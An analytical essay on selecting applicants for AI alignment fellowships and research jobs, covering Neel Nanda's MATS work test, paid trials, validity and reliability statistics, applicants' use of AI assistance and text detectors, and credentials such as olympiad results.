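In Nanda's ideal application, the applicant teaches him something new by forming a hypothesis about a model, gathering evidence for and against it, and explaining the evidence clearly. Nanda values clear writing, technical skill, truth-seeking, scepticism, pragmatism and good taste, by which he means choosing interesting problems and making good decisions.

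Neel Nanda invited about 32 applicants to a paid five-week online phase. They prepared part-time for three weeks, then worked full-time in pairs on a two-week research sprint. Based largely on their sprint projects, Nanda chose about eight of them for the 12-week in-person programme, where pairs write a paper and meet him for an hour and a half a week. MATS reports that he had already used a month of remote training and a sprint to choose fellows for winter 2023–24. The plan for the next round, in summer 2026, was again to invite about 32 people and then choose about eight (Ha, 2025, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*).

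Nanda asks for so much effort because he wants to find the best applicants, not just those who look good on paper. He also thinks the task is a fairly realistic simulation of research, and he tried to design it so that applicants learn something useful even if he rejects them. But he admits that his assessments of applicants' potential are still "super noisy".

By August 2025, almost all the fellows in his recent cohorts had published a conference paper as a joint first author. Seven former fellows were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led teams at the UK's AI Security Institute. The process admits people without obvious credentials. Five of his eight fellows in summer 2025 had little previous experience of interpretability, and his four most recent cohorts included seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and two quantitative traders.

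These results don't show that the work test is a good predictor, because there is no comparison group. Mentorship may explain much of the success, as it may for the fellows at Anthropic, which selected them differently. Some of Nanda's successes were also easy to predict. Arthur Conmy, who now works for him at Google DeepMind, had already written several good interpretability papers when he joined the stream.

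The people who fall short in the sprint are the closest thing to a comparison group. In summer 2025, Nanda helped eight to ten of them write papers based on their sprint projects, and five found other mentors at MATS. If about 24 people fell short that year, at least a third of them still produced a paper. Nanda's first stage may be good at finding capable people, but producing a paper is not enough evidence that he chose the right eight.

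Nanda's process would be fairly easy to study. Everyone in the online phase does a sprint, including the people he later turns away, so he could check how well grades on the 12-hour task predict grades on the sprint. Four rounds would include about 128 people, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25. Someone who hadn't seen the original applications would have to grade the sprints. The MATS selection analysis doesn't show how well the task predicts sprint grades, because it leaves Nanda's stream out of its stream-by-stream comparisons.

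### Shorter tests and longer trials

Most organisations set much shorter tests. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, gives candidates a take-home task of 2 to 2.5 hours after a screening call (*Careers at Apollo*). The task closely resembles the job, and candidates who pass usually have three one-hour interviews about real work. Candidates for one contract job had three hours to turn an evaluation that Apollo supplied into a three-minute demonstration (*Evals Demonstration Engineer (Contract)*). That is a good test for a job making demonstrations, but a fellowship mentor would learn little from it about a candidate's research ability.

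Constellation's Astra fellowship in Berkeley uses a short test that is closer to Nanda's task. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), an applicant's account, describes the assessment for the empirical track, in which applicants get a topic and have five hours to form hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which both take Astra fellows, also sent the applicant their own work tests in the form of essay prompts. In these essays, applicants may have to suggest research questions or give their thoughts on a particular research agenda.

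MATS's standardised assessments for its Empirical track are also shorter than Nanda's task. For the cohort starting in January 2027, applicants take one or two, covering research taste and technical skill, and MATS tells them to expect the coding assessment to take 3 to 5 hours. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a test of research taste that one successful applicant took in the previous round, which lasted about an hour and a half. The applicant read about a fictional situation involving AI, proposed hypotheses and decided which to follow up first. Because they ran no experiments, the test could assess their judgment separately from their coding speed, but not how they would respond when an experiment went wrong.

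A paid work trial lasts longer than a work test and puts the candidate among the people they would work with. METR gives candidates take-home tests, then typically an in-person trial of about two days, and pays for both where visa rules and other restrictions allow (METR's *Careers*). Its hiring process for a remote junior post, which closed to applications in January 2024, usually ended with a trial of a few weeks (METR's *Research Assistant*). FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, starts with a 72-minute programming test for engineering candidates and ends with a paid trial of up to a week (FAR.AI's *Research Engineer*). Its trial for scientists lasts one to two weeks (FAR.AI's *Research Scientist*).

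FAR.AI advertises engineering salaries of $100,000 to $190,000 a year. At those rates, a week's trial would cost about $1,900 to $3,700 and take up some of a supervisor's time. That is cheap compared with hiring the wrong person for a year, but far too expensive to offer to hundreds of applicants.

The longest trial is at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which offers visiting posts that usually last ten weeks. Most of ARC's team started this way. ARC will consider hiring someone directly into a permanent post, but it sets significantly higher requirements for direct hires. In effect, it accepts ten weeks of observed work in place of a longer record, which helps unpublished applicants.

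### How well work samples predict performance

Psychologists have compared work sample results with later job performance for decades, and their estimates of how well the tests predict performance have fallen. Hunter and Hunter (1984), in *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance*, put the average validity of work sample tests at 0.54, slightly above their figure of 0.53 for ability tests. But the ability test figure is for entry-level jobs, while the work sample figure is for choosing among people by how well they already do the work. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), who reviewed 85 years of research on selection methods, also described work samples as a method for experienced workers.

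Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005), in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, reanalyzed the older literature and concluded that work samples predict job performance less well than people had thought. They found an average correlation of 0.26, or 0.33 after correcting for the unreliability of the performance measures. Sackett and colleagues (2021) later argued that many earlier reviews had corrected wrongly for range restriction, inflating the figures for several other methods. Their revised estimates are 0.33 for work samples, 0.31 for general ability tests and 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions.

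At a 5% acceptance rate, a test with a validity of 0.33 would still raise average performance by about 0.7 standard deviations. But a programme shouldn't assume that its own test has average validity. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett and colleagues stress that validity varies around the mean and that employers should pay attention to this variation.

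These studies mostly concern ordinary jobs, where a test can reproduce a large part of the work. An afternoon's experiment leaves out much of what a researcher does over a year, such as abandoning a project that has stopped making progress. A test also measures what people can do now, but fellowship selectors want to know what they could do after months of training, which may be quite different for a beginner. A validity of about 0.3 is a reasonable first guess for a 12-hour research task, but the real figure in alignment is unknown.

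Some old evidence also supports trials. Hunter and Hunter estimated what it would cost the US government to replace ability tests with other methods for entry-level jobs. Job tryouts, in which an employer takes people on and keeps those who do well, would be the least costly replacement, losing $3.12 billion a year. Selecting by age would be the most costly, losing $15.89 billion a year.

### Why one task is a noisy measure

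A candidate's score on a research task depends partly on skill and partly on luck, such as whether their first hypothesis happened to be right. If luck on one task is unrelated to luck on another comparable task, the correlation between scores on the two tasks, called reliability, equals the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill.

Adding together the scores from *n* tasks multiplies the variance due to skill by *n*², because skilled people tend to do well on all of them. It multiplies the variance due to luck only by *n*, because good and bad luck partly cancel. If one task has reliability *r*, the total therefore has

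reliability of *n* tasks = *n*²*r* / (*n*²*r* + *n*(1 − *r*)) = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With a reliability of 0.4 for a single task, which is an illustration and not a measured value, it gives these results:

| Number of tasks | Reliability of the total | Chance that the more skilled of two random applicants scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 72% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 77% |
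| 4 | 0.73 | 83% |
| 8 | 0.84 | 87% |

The last column assumes that skill and luck follow bell curves. After one task, the selector would put more than a quarter of pairs of candidates in the wrong order, even if the task tests exactly the right skill. Each further task helps less than the one before.

The MATS selection analysis has scores for 394 people who took a two-part test of research taste in summer 2026. *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports a correlation of 0.64 between the parts, so by the formula the whole test should have a reliability of about 2 × 0.64 / 1.64, or 0.78. The study suggests dropping one part because the two overlap, but two good measures of the same skill would be expected to overlap. Dropping a part would lower the test's correlation with any later outcome by about a tenth, which may be worth it if it halves the time applicants spend.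 The 0.78 probably overstates how well scores would predict performance on a different test, because both parts used the same scenario, which gave an advantage to anyone who happened to find it easy.

A reliable test can still be a weak predictor. Applicants whom MATS's streams later ranked averaged 54.2 on this test, compared with 50.4 for the rest, and the spread of scores implies an AUC of about 0.64. On a separate writing test for policy applicants, both groups averaged 3.2, despite the claim in the study's commentary that ranked applicants scored visibly higher.

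Selecting in stages makes sense because setting four long tasks for everyone would waste applicants' time. Suppose 320 people apply for eight places and each task takes 12 hours. Four tasks for everyone would take applicants 15,360 hours in total, while one task for everyone and three more for the best 32 would take 4,992. Those 32 will on average have been lucky as well as skilled on the first task, so there is good reason to judge them again on new work, as Nanda does.

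Staging also has a drawback, because later stages can't recover anyone the first one removed. With a reliability of 0.4, only about five of the eight most skilled applicants would reach the top 32. If the programme invited 64 people, about six would. Letting people reapply also helps, since one of the eight strongest would have about a 59% chance of passing the first stage in one attempt and about an 83% chance of passing at least once in two attempts against similar competition. Nanda encourages unsuccessful candidates to try again.

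### What can go wrong

Luck with the topic can affect scores on even a simple test. For an internship at CHAI, an AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley, the applicant yeedrag had a choice of three programming problems. They chose byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into pieces for a language model, and got full marks. They had heard that the tree search problem was very hard, and they advise others to avoid it. If CHAI compares scores directly, the results partly reflect which problem each applicant chose.

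Giving everyone the same problem avoids this, but it doesn't show whether they can choose a good one. Nanda lets applicants choose, so luck plays a larger part. A sensible 12-hour project can easily find nothing, and a mentor who hopes to learn something new will naturally prefer the applicant whose guess worked. Graders can reduce this effect by asking whether the question was worth testing given what the applicant knew at the start, and by giving a careful negative result nearly as much credit as a positive one.

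Prior familiarity is harder to remove. A 20-hour limit doesn't count the months someone may have spent learning the tools, which favours people who have more free time. lmmontoya-ai had been working through ARENA, a training course in the relevant programming, before starting the task. Willingness to prepare is a good sign, but if a newcomer and someone with a year's experience produce equally good write-ups, the newcomer has probably learned faster and may have more potential. A grader can only allow for this by asking about earlier experience, which gives applicants a reason to understate it. A standard topic that few people know would help, provided that everyone gets the same background reading.

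Working in pairs makes the sprint more realistic, since Nanda's fellows also write their papers in pairs, but it makes each person harder to judge. If both partners' abilities matter equally to a project and people pair up at random, even a perfectly accurate project grade would correlate at only 1/√2, or 0.71, with either partner's ability. Two one-week sprints with different partners would raise this to about 0.82, but leave less time for each project. A selector can also ask partners separately why they made the main decisions. In practice, people don't pair up at random. If strong candidates find each other, the project grade is a better guide to each one's ability, but a strong candidate who knows nobody may end up with a weak partner.

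Grading also takes a lot of time. In 2025 Nanda planned to release decisions 18 days after the deadline. If 300 people applied and each write-up took 15 minutes to read, grading would take 75 hours. Reading every summary for three minutes and then the best 100 write-ups for 20 minutes each would take about 48 hours, but it would give an even larger advantage to people who write good summaries. A second grader makes the grades more consistent, but only another task can correct for a lucky topic, because both graders read the same project.

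Short tests may also reward speed over judgment. In an interview for a Google DeepMind stream at Astra, yeedrag had about seven minutes for a coding problem, didn't finish it and explained the solution aloud instead. Astra still made them an offer, so the interviewers evidently didn't require a finished answer. On an automatically marked test, a candidate can't get credit for a spoken explanation. Five hours is also very little time to run an experiment, doubt the result and check it. A candidate who skips the check will have more to present and may look like the better researcher.

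Nanda argues that research taste takes a long time to learn but very little time to use. If so, a short task can show some of it, for instance in what the applicant decides to test first, but not whether they would still make good decisions three months into a project. A work trial is better for this because a supervisor can criticise the first result and see what the candidate does next. Evaluators could do the same on a smaller scale in a take-home test by sending applicants one serious objection to their write-up and paying them for two more hours to respond.

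## How AI assistance changes what written work and code show

An applicant can answer an objection to a take-home write-up by pasting it into a language model and sending back the output, so the reply may not reflect the applicant's own understanding. The same is true of almost everything applicants write at home, from motivation statements to the code for an experiment. How much less selectors learn from this work depends on how much of what they wanted to measure can be supplied by the model.

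### Why effort used to reveal ability

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a demanding task can reveal ability even if the employer has no use for what it produces. The task separates strong applicants from weak ones if acceptance is worth the effort for the strong applicants but not for the weak ones.

Suppose 20 of the 100 applicants to a programme are strong. The programme interviews anyone who sends a good research proposal, and each applicant would spend up to 40 hours to get an interview.

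| | Strong applicant | Weak applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Hours needed without AI | 10 | 60 |
| Net gain from writing the proposal | +30 | −20 |
| Hours needed with AI | 3 | 5 |
| Net gain from writing the proposal | +37 | +35 |

Without AI, only the 20 strong applicants out of 100 find a good proposal worth writing, so the programme interviews exactly those 20. Once applicants can use AI, all 100 send a good proposal, and the programme can no longer use proposals to identify the strong applicants.

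If the programme still has time for only 20 interviews and draws lots, each applicant has a one-in-five chance of an interview, and that chance is worth 8 hours of work to them. Weak applicants will still spend 5 hours applying. But a strong applicant who refuses to use AI would have to spend 10 hours, and would do better not to apply. Asking for a longer proposal makes this worse, because it adds many hours of work for the honest applicant and very few for the AI user.

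The model omits what a selector learns from the proposal's content. A mentor learns something about the applicant from an original idea, no matter how long it took to develop, unless a language model supplied the idea too.

### What happened to cover letters

The best field evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for small jobs and send a short written proposal with each bid. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score how well each proposal was tailored to the job.

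Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal one standard deviation better than average raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. By mid-2024, it helped only as much as bidding $15 less. Before the release, better proposals also predicted which hired workers would finish the job with a five-star rating. That link disappeared in the later sample, which included 1,659 hires, enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one. The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63.

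Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the earlier market and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Part of the effect arises because more able workers on the site tend to charge more, so they are hired less when employers choose on price. Fellowships usually pay everyone the same, so that part wouldn't apply to them.

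Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website around April 2023, when it gave workers on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a cover letter for them. They used data on 5.8 million bids over eight months to compare how letters changed among workers with and without access to the tool. Using it made letters about 1.3 standard deviations more tailored. Workers who had previously written the most generic letters gained the most from access.

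Employers noticed quickly, and the link between a tailored letter and a callback (a private conversation with the employer) fell by 52% overall, by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some applicants who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT instead, but employers evidently trusted all letters less, including those that applicants had written themselves.

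Employers relied more on reputation instead. The link between callbacks and a worker's score for past jobs on the site grew by 22%, which Cui and colleagues warn may favour established workers over newcomers. They found no change in the total number of hires or completed jobs, but that doesn't rule out a change in who got the work.

Workers on Freelancer.com spent an average of about a minute and a half reading the job description and writing their proposal, so these studies are more relevant to the short answers on an application form than to a 12-hour research task. The shift to reputation should still concern alignment programmes, because if selectors stop trusting essays and rely on references and famous employers, applicants with little published work will have fewer ways to show what they can do.

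### Applicants flagged for misusing AI

MATS had a clear case of this problem when it selected its summer 2026 cohort. Many of its streams used an optional test of research taste, and the MATS selection analysis reports the results in *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* MATS marked 24 of the 393 people with scores as having cheated with AI. Those 24 averaged 64.2 on the test, almost the same as the 64.4 averaged by the 55 people in the top tier. But streams ranked only 3 of the 24 marked for cheating (12%), compared with 26 of the 55 in the top tier (47%).

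The analysis concludes that streams discounted the high scores because of the evidence of misuse. This may be right, but the streams could also have found the rest of these applications weak. They ranked people in the lowest tier at the same rate, 12%. A sample of 24 people is large enough to show that flagged applicants did worse than the top tier, but too small to establish that they did worse than the average test-taker, whose chance was 26%.

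A bigger concern is that if AI help typically produces a top-tier score, some of the 55 people in that tier may also have used it without being caught. The analysis doesn't describe how MATS identified the 24 people it flagged. If graders were more suspicious of very good answers, that partly explains the flagged group's high average, and people who used AI less well may be undetected in the lower tiers.

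### What a text detector can tell a selector

MATS also ran applicants' written answers through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. According to *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, another part of the analysis, 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%) had at least one answer that Pangram scored 0.9 or higher out of 1. The rate was 7% for one writing sample and about 51% for the technical governance questions.

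Applicants whose answers scored high for AI-written text did somewhat worse. The question about the applicant's theory of change had the most answers. Streams later ranked 5.1% of applicants whose answers to it looked AI-written and 9.7% of those whose answers looked human-written. Across all answers, the scores predicted who would be ranked only slightly better than guessing (AUC 0.57).

The analysis calls this an implicit penalty, but states that it could not determine whether reviewers marked people down for using AI or the AI-written answers were just worse. Weaker applicants may also be more likely to use AI, so they may have been rejected for reasons other than their answers.

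According to the analysis, false positives are a risk, especially for non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT or Grammarly to edit their own writing. The analysis gives no measured error rate for Pangram. Cui and colleagues call current detectors "error-prone and unreliable", but they cite a 2023 study, which is too old to show how well Pangram works now.

The error rate matters a great deal if a programme rejects people because of a flag. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the applicants who used AI:

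| Share of applicants who used AI | Honest applicants wrongly flagged | Share of flagged applicants who are innocent |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 3% |
| 30% | 10% | 21% |
| 5% | 1% | 17% |
| 5% | 10% | 68% |

Running an AI-text detector on several answers per person makes false accusations more likely. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest answers and its errors are independent, an honest applicant who submits five answers has about a 5% chance of at least one flag.

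If MATS still has the essays from its first open applications, for summer 2022, it could estimate the detector's false positive rate itself. Those essays came in before ChatGPT existed, so nearly every flag would be a mistake. MATS could also check whether the detector makes more mistakes with non-native speakers.

A detector of AI-written text examines only the prose, so even a perfect one would not show where the idea came from, which is what selectors care about most. An applicant who asks a model for a research proposal and rewrites it by hand would pass, while one who has an original idea and asks a model to fix the grammar might be flagged.

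### Four kinds of rule

The MATS selection analysis recommended a more explicit policy on AI, both to deter its use and to be fairer to applicants. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS tells applicants that it monitors for the use of language models and may disqualify anyone who used one without permission.

A ban like this is simple to explain but hard to enforce. In the earlier example, a weak applicant can spend 5 hours with AI to get an interview worth 40 hours to them. If applicants who are caught lose only the interview, the programme would have to catch more than 87.5% of cheats to make cheating not worthwhile. If they also lose the equivalent of another 80 hours, say because their chances in later rounds are ruined, catching 30% is enough. But a harsher penalty also does more harm to anyone the programme wrongly accuses.

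Anthropic used to ask job applicants not to use AI assistants in their applications, according to 404 Media's *AI Company Asks Job Applicants Not to Use AI in Job Applications*. It had changed this policy by July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) sets different rules for each stage. Applicants should write the first draft of their résumé and answers themselves, but can then use Claude to improve it and to prepare for interviews. They can't use Claude in take-home assessments or live interviews unless Anthropic tells them otherwise.

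*Guidelines for the Use of AI Tools in Application Materials*, from Unidata, a US geoscience data programme, sets a similar rule. Applicants may use AI as they would use a colleague to discuss ideas or a friend to proofread, but shouldn't have it write the whole response. Both rules are hard to check because a reader sees only the final text and can't tell whether AI polished the applicant's draft or generated it.

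Other programmes ask applicants to disclose their use of AI. The *AI and LLM Usage Policy* of TARDIS, an open-source astrophysics project, requires contributors to say when they have used AI and to be able to explain any code it wrote. The project disqualifies anyone who fails either requirement. The second requirement is more useful because a mentor can check it in a conversation. If selectors mark applicants down for disclosing AI use, a disclosure requirement alone mostly penalises honest people.

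Nanda lets applicants to his MATS stream use language models for anything, and strongly recommends it, because he wants to know how well they will do research with the tools they would really have. Applicants are responsible for the quality of their code and writing, and he rejects write-ups that read like careless machine prose. Because the models are allowed, applicants can't gain an unfair advantage by using them secretly. However, the policy gives some advantage to people who can pay for better models. The standard also has to rise as models improve, since a write-up that took a capable person to produce in August 2025, when Nanda set this rule, may take much less skill now.

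A programme can also control the AI assistance applicants use. MATS gave applicants for its autumn 2026 cohort a coding test in which they wrote evaluations of a language model's outputs with the help of a built-in AI assistant. This was meant to give everyone the same help, but a test like this may partly measure patience with an unfamiliar tool. One applicant found the instructions confusing and the assistant so poor that they spent much of the test struggling. They scored 435 out of 600 and still won a place.

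### Whether selectors should measure people with or without AI

The argument for allowing AI is that alignment researchers already use it for much of their work. A programme that tests people without it may reject someone who would do excellent research with an assistant and choose someone whose main advantage is writing code quickly by hand. On this view, a mentor has little reason to care how well a fellow codes alone if the fellow will always have a model to write the code.

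The opposing argument is that AI help hides the judgment selectors are looking for. A fellow has to decide what to test and notice when a model has given them a wrong answer. If a model wrote the proposal and chose the experiment, the selector learns about the model's judgment rather than the candidate's. Anthropic seems to partly agree. It tells candidates that its staff use Claude every day, but it bans Claude from assessments by default so that it can see candidates' own skills.

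Both sides want to know what a person adds to the model, but they disagree about whether a task done with AI can show this. The answer depends on the task. If a model can produce a top-tier answer alone, the applicant has nothing left to add. The scores of the 24 flagged applicants suggest that a model could nearly do this on MATS's taste test in 2026.

Programmes can check how well AI does on a test before they use it. Staff could give the task to a current model 20 times, with no more guidance than a lazy applicant would provide, and have graders score its answers alongside real ones without knowing which are which. If the model's answers score near the top, the programme should supervise the test or replace it. If they score near the middle, the programme can allow AI and look for applicants who do clearly better than the model did.

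There is some evidence that people still add something to AI-written text. Cui and colleagues found that workers who were already good writers before the tool arrived spent longer editing its drafts. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer editing, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, an increase equal to about two-thirds of the average rate for AI-assisted applications. Workers may have edited more carefully when they suited the job, so editing may not explain the whole increase.

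Nobody seems to have tested whether work done with or without AI better predicts how well someone will do alignment research. A programme could set its fellows two comparable tasks in their first week, one with AI and one without, and later check which score better predicted the quality of their research.

### What has lost value and what has kept it

Short, polished text written at home has probably lost the most value as evidence of ability. This includes motivation statements, paper summaries and answers tailored to a mentor's interests. Working code for a standard problem has lost nearly as much, because selectors can no longer assume that the applicant could have written it without AI. Time limits do little to prevent AI use, since a model can answer in seconds. The first stage of MATS selection now includes a 20-minute reasoning test, which would be easy to cheat on if applicants take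 it unsupervised.

Bad work is still informative, sometimes more so than before AI assistance was available. If a programme allows AI, an applicant who submits a confused proposal or broken code has failed to fix problems that a model could have pointed out for free. The same inference doesn't hold under a ban, where clumsy English may just mean that the applicant followed the rules.

Writing from before late 2022 is as useful as ever for judging applicants, but few beginners have any. Longer projects are still somewhat useful if they contain a result that the selector can check and that a current model wouldn't find alone. References have probably lost less value than essays, provided that the referee watched the applicant work. A referee who saw only the finished project is no better placed than the selector to judge how much of it the applicant did.

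Live conversation has kept the most value. For one MATS stream in 2026, a successful applicant received a paper the day before a 25-minute interview, presented it briefly and then discussed their research interests. An applicant can prepare the presentation with AI, but has to answer follow-up questions alone. The interviewer also asked about a submitted essay, which is a good way to find out whether the applicant understands it.

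Twenty-minute interviews with all of the roughly 600 people who reached the last stage of selection for MATS's summer 2026 cohort would take 200 hours. Interviewing only those a stream is about to rank would take far less time, but it wouldn't help honest applicants who had already lost their places to people with more polished essays. A programme could reduce this problem by also interviewing a random tenth of the people who pass the first stage, and telling everyone in advance that it will ask them to explain what they wrote.

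## Degrees, elite affiliations and olympiad results

Selectors use degrees, well-known universities and employers, and competition results as proxies for how well an applicant would do alignment research, although none of them is a sample of that research. Written applications are becoming less informative because applicants can generate a polished essay overnight. This gives selectors more reason to look at what applicants achieved before they applied, such as a doctorate or an olympiad medal, which they can't generate.

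### What different credentials measure

Credentials are quick to read. Roughly 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. A reader who spent ten seconds on each applicant's education would finish in about six hours, while spending 15 minutes on each application would take 550 hours. Credentials are also hard to fake, because universities can confirm degrees and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) publishes its results. Finally, the institutions that award credentials have already filtered candidates, often with more time and information than a fellowship has.

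However, that earlier filter may have selected for something else. A doctorate shows several years of study and usually a finished research project. A bachelor's degree mostly shows that someone can learn material and pass exams. A place at a famous university reflects an admissions committee's judgment, often of a 17-year-old. An olympiad score measures how well a teenager solved very hard problems within a time limit, which depends on training as well as talent.

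Several impressive credentials on a CV can also provide little more information than one. A university may have admitted someone because of a medal, and an employer may then have hired them because of the university. Two uncorrelated signals that each have a validity of 0.3 have a combined validity of about 0.42. If their correlation is 0.7, the combined validity is only about 0.33, so the second signal adds very little.

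### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which each country enters up to six school students, who attempt six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum of 42. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed the 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. Their average score was 16, with a standard deviation of 11. The study recorded who earned a PhD in mathematics and how many mathematical papers and citations each person had by 2015. It also recorded who received either of two rare honours: an invitation to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians, or the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics.

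| Outcome | Share of all participants | Change for each extra point |
|---|---|---|
| PhD in mathematics | 22% | +1 percentage point |
| Publications in mathematics | – | +2.6% |
| Citations in mathematics | – | +4.3% |
| Invited to speak at the Congress | 1% | +0.1 percentage points |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | +0.03 percentage points |

These figures compare people from the same country and control for the year they competed. Points on the harder problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones.

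The effect on PhDs is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.27, which is impressive for an exam taken years earlier. The correlation should be larger among all students, because everyone in this sample had already made a national team. The study also includes everyone who competed, whatever they did afterwards, so it avoids the main problem with MATS's data.

Career choice must explain part of the effect on publications, since people who leave mathematics soon stop publishing in it. But IMO scores also seem to reflect ability. Among people with a PhD in mathematics, IMO medallists, especially gold medallists, published more and were cited more than graduates of the ten leading departments.

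Agarwal and Gaule's most quoted result is that a gold medallist is fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a PhD from a top-ten department. This rests on only about nine Fields medallists, or 0.2% of the sample. The prize is also limited to mathematicians aged 40 or under, which favours people who showed promise early.

### The gap between rich and poor countries

The same IMO score predicts less mathematics from someone who competed for a poorer country. Agarwal and Gaule compared participants with equal scores from the same year:

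| Country's income group | PhD in mathematics | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −15 percentage points | −29% | −43% |
| Lower middle | −10 percentage points | −18% | −27% |
| Upper middle | −4 percentage points | −8% | −16% |

All differences are relative to high-income countries, where 26% of participants earned a PhD in mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule report gaps of 34% for publications and 56% for citations for low-income countries, but those are differences in logarithms, which overstate large percentage falls, so the table converts them to percentage differences.

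A participant from a low-income country would need to score about 12 points higher, which is more than a standard deviation, to have the same expected number of publications as one from a high-income country.

The study can't establish what causes the gap. Agarwal and Gaule suggest that students in poorer countries may train harder for the contest, so that the same score reflects less ability, or may care more about using it to get into a university. But richer countries presumably offer better training, and poorer countries tend to have weaker universities and fewer attractive research jobs. If opportunity explains most of the gap, a selector would be wrong to mark down a medallist from a poor country, because the fellowship might provide what that person had lacked.

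### Whether olympiad results carry over to alignment

Olympiad problems differ from research even in mathematics. Contestants know that each problem has a solution, and they must find it quickly without books or colleagues. Researchers also have to form concepts and hypotheses, and may work on something that proves impossible. The mathematician Goro Shimura, quoted in *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and "Genius"*, thought such problems artificial and dependent on tricks, and wrote that serious young mathematicians would lose nothing by ignoring the contest. He may be right that they don't need it, but in the IMO data, doing well still predicts success in mathematics.

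Empirical alignment work is further from olympiad mathematics, since a fellow may spend most of a project finding bugs, cleaning data and deciding whether a surprising result is real. Agarwal and Gaule counted only mathematical publications, so a medallist who became an excellent machine learning researcher could appear to have left research. Their data on medallists' jobs offer the closest test of other fields. Each extra olympiad point raised the chance of working in academic mathematics by 0.7 percentage points, but the chance of working in another academic field by only 0.2 percentage points.

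In a later paper, *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) covered more subjects. They matched participants in five olympiads to the winners of 126 major science prizes between 2010 and 2023. They also checked how many of the top 100 scorers in each olympiad in 2000 went on to earn a PhD in any subject.

| Olympiad | Major prizes won by participants | Top scorers in 2000 who earned a PhD |
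|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | about 88 | 65% |
| Informatics | 10 | 46% |
| Physics | 9 | 66% |
| Chemistry | 1 | 66% |
| Biology | 0 | 48% |

Eleven of the prizes won by IMO participants were outside mathematics, so the IMO's predictive power isn't limited to its own subject. The informatics olympiad, which tests programming and algorithms, is the closest to empirical alignment work. Its low prize count is hard to interpret because the contest began only in 1989, so its alumni have had less time to win prizes. Many strong programmers also go into industry, where they rarely win science prizes.

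Agarwal and colleagues point out that three members of OpenAI's founding team (Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman) had competed in olympiads. But, like the researchers who got jobs through their blog posts, these three are known because they succeeded.

One in 56 IMO gold medallists went on to win a major prize, compared with one in 862 graduates of Caltech, the most successful of the leading universities in the study. This doesn't justify a fellowship preferring medallists by anything like that margin, because prizes mostly go to people at the very top of their fields, while a fellowship needs people who can finish a good first project. The Caltech figure also includes many graduates who never wanted to be scientists, whereas those who apply to a research fellowship evidently do.

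A selector can infer very little from a candidate's lack of an olympiad medal. About 95% of the prizewinners had never competed in any of the five olympiads, and even among those in mathematics, about 87% had never competed in the IMO.

### Grades, test scores and research careers

Agarwal and colleagues leave open how well other early signals, such as grades and entrance exams, predict a scientific career. Biomedical programmes have studied this among the students they admitted. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) examines programmes that train doctors to do research. It uses national data on 4,659 alumni of 80 programmes and a smaller set on 593 people at two medical schools, the University of Pennsylvania and Albert Einstein, of whom 523 had graduated and 70 had withdrawn.

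The study trained a statistical model on 70% of the people and tested it on the rest, which avoids the overfitting that weakens some of the MATS regressions. The model used undergraduate grades, medical school admission test scores, the time between college and the programme, and personal characteristics such as age and sex. It couldn't predict who would finish the programme within eight years, who would later work somewhere that suited the training, such as a university or research institute, or who would spend at least half their time on research.

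For the two schools, Brass and colleagues added the score that the admissions committee gave each applicant after reading the whole application and interviewing them. The model still couldn't predict who would withdraw, and the applicants' data didn't predict the number of papers from their PhDs or the prestige of the journals. Adding those papers to the model didn't help predict where people would later work either, though only 255 people were far enough into their careers to be included in that test.

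This result is discouraging for admissions committees, but Brass and colleagues set a fairly high bar for prediction, treating an AUC of 0.70 as the lowest acceptable value. For an outcome that half of people achieve, an AUC of 0.70 requires a correlation of about 0.44. A signal with a correlation of 0.3 would reach an AUC of only about 0.64 and count as a failure, even though it could be very useful to a programme that accepts one applicant in twenty. The average admission test score did differ between alumni who ended up in suitable and unsuitable workplaces, but the two groups overlapped too much for the score to be of much use in predicting any individual's outcome.

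Everyone in the study had also been admitted, and Brass and colleagues acknowledge that the committees' scores for these people may have been too similar to be informative. Such range restriction is a less convincing explanation for the poor predictions from grades. Grades in the national data ranged from 2.09 to 4.00 on a four-point scale, and comparing only the top and bottom fifths didn't improve the predictions.

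How well grades predict success also depends on how success is measured. A doctor who moves to private practice may be a good researcher who wanted more money or different work, and grades are unlikely to predict that decision. Alignment programmes have the same problem if they count only jobs in the field as success.

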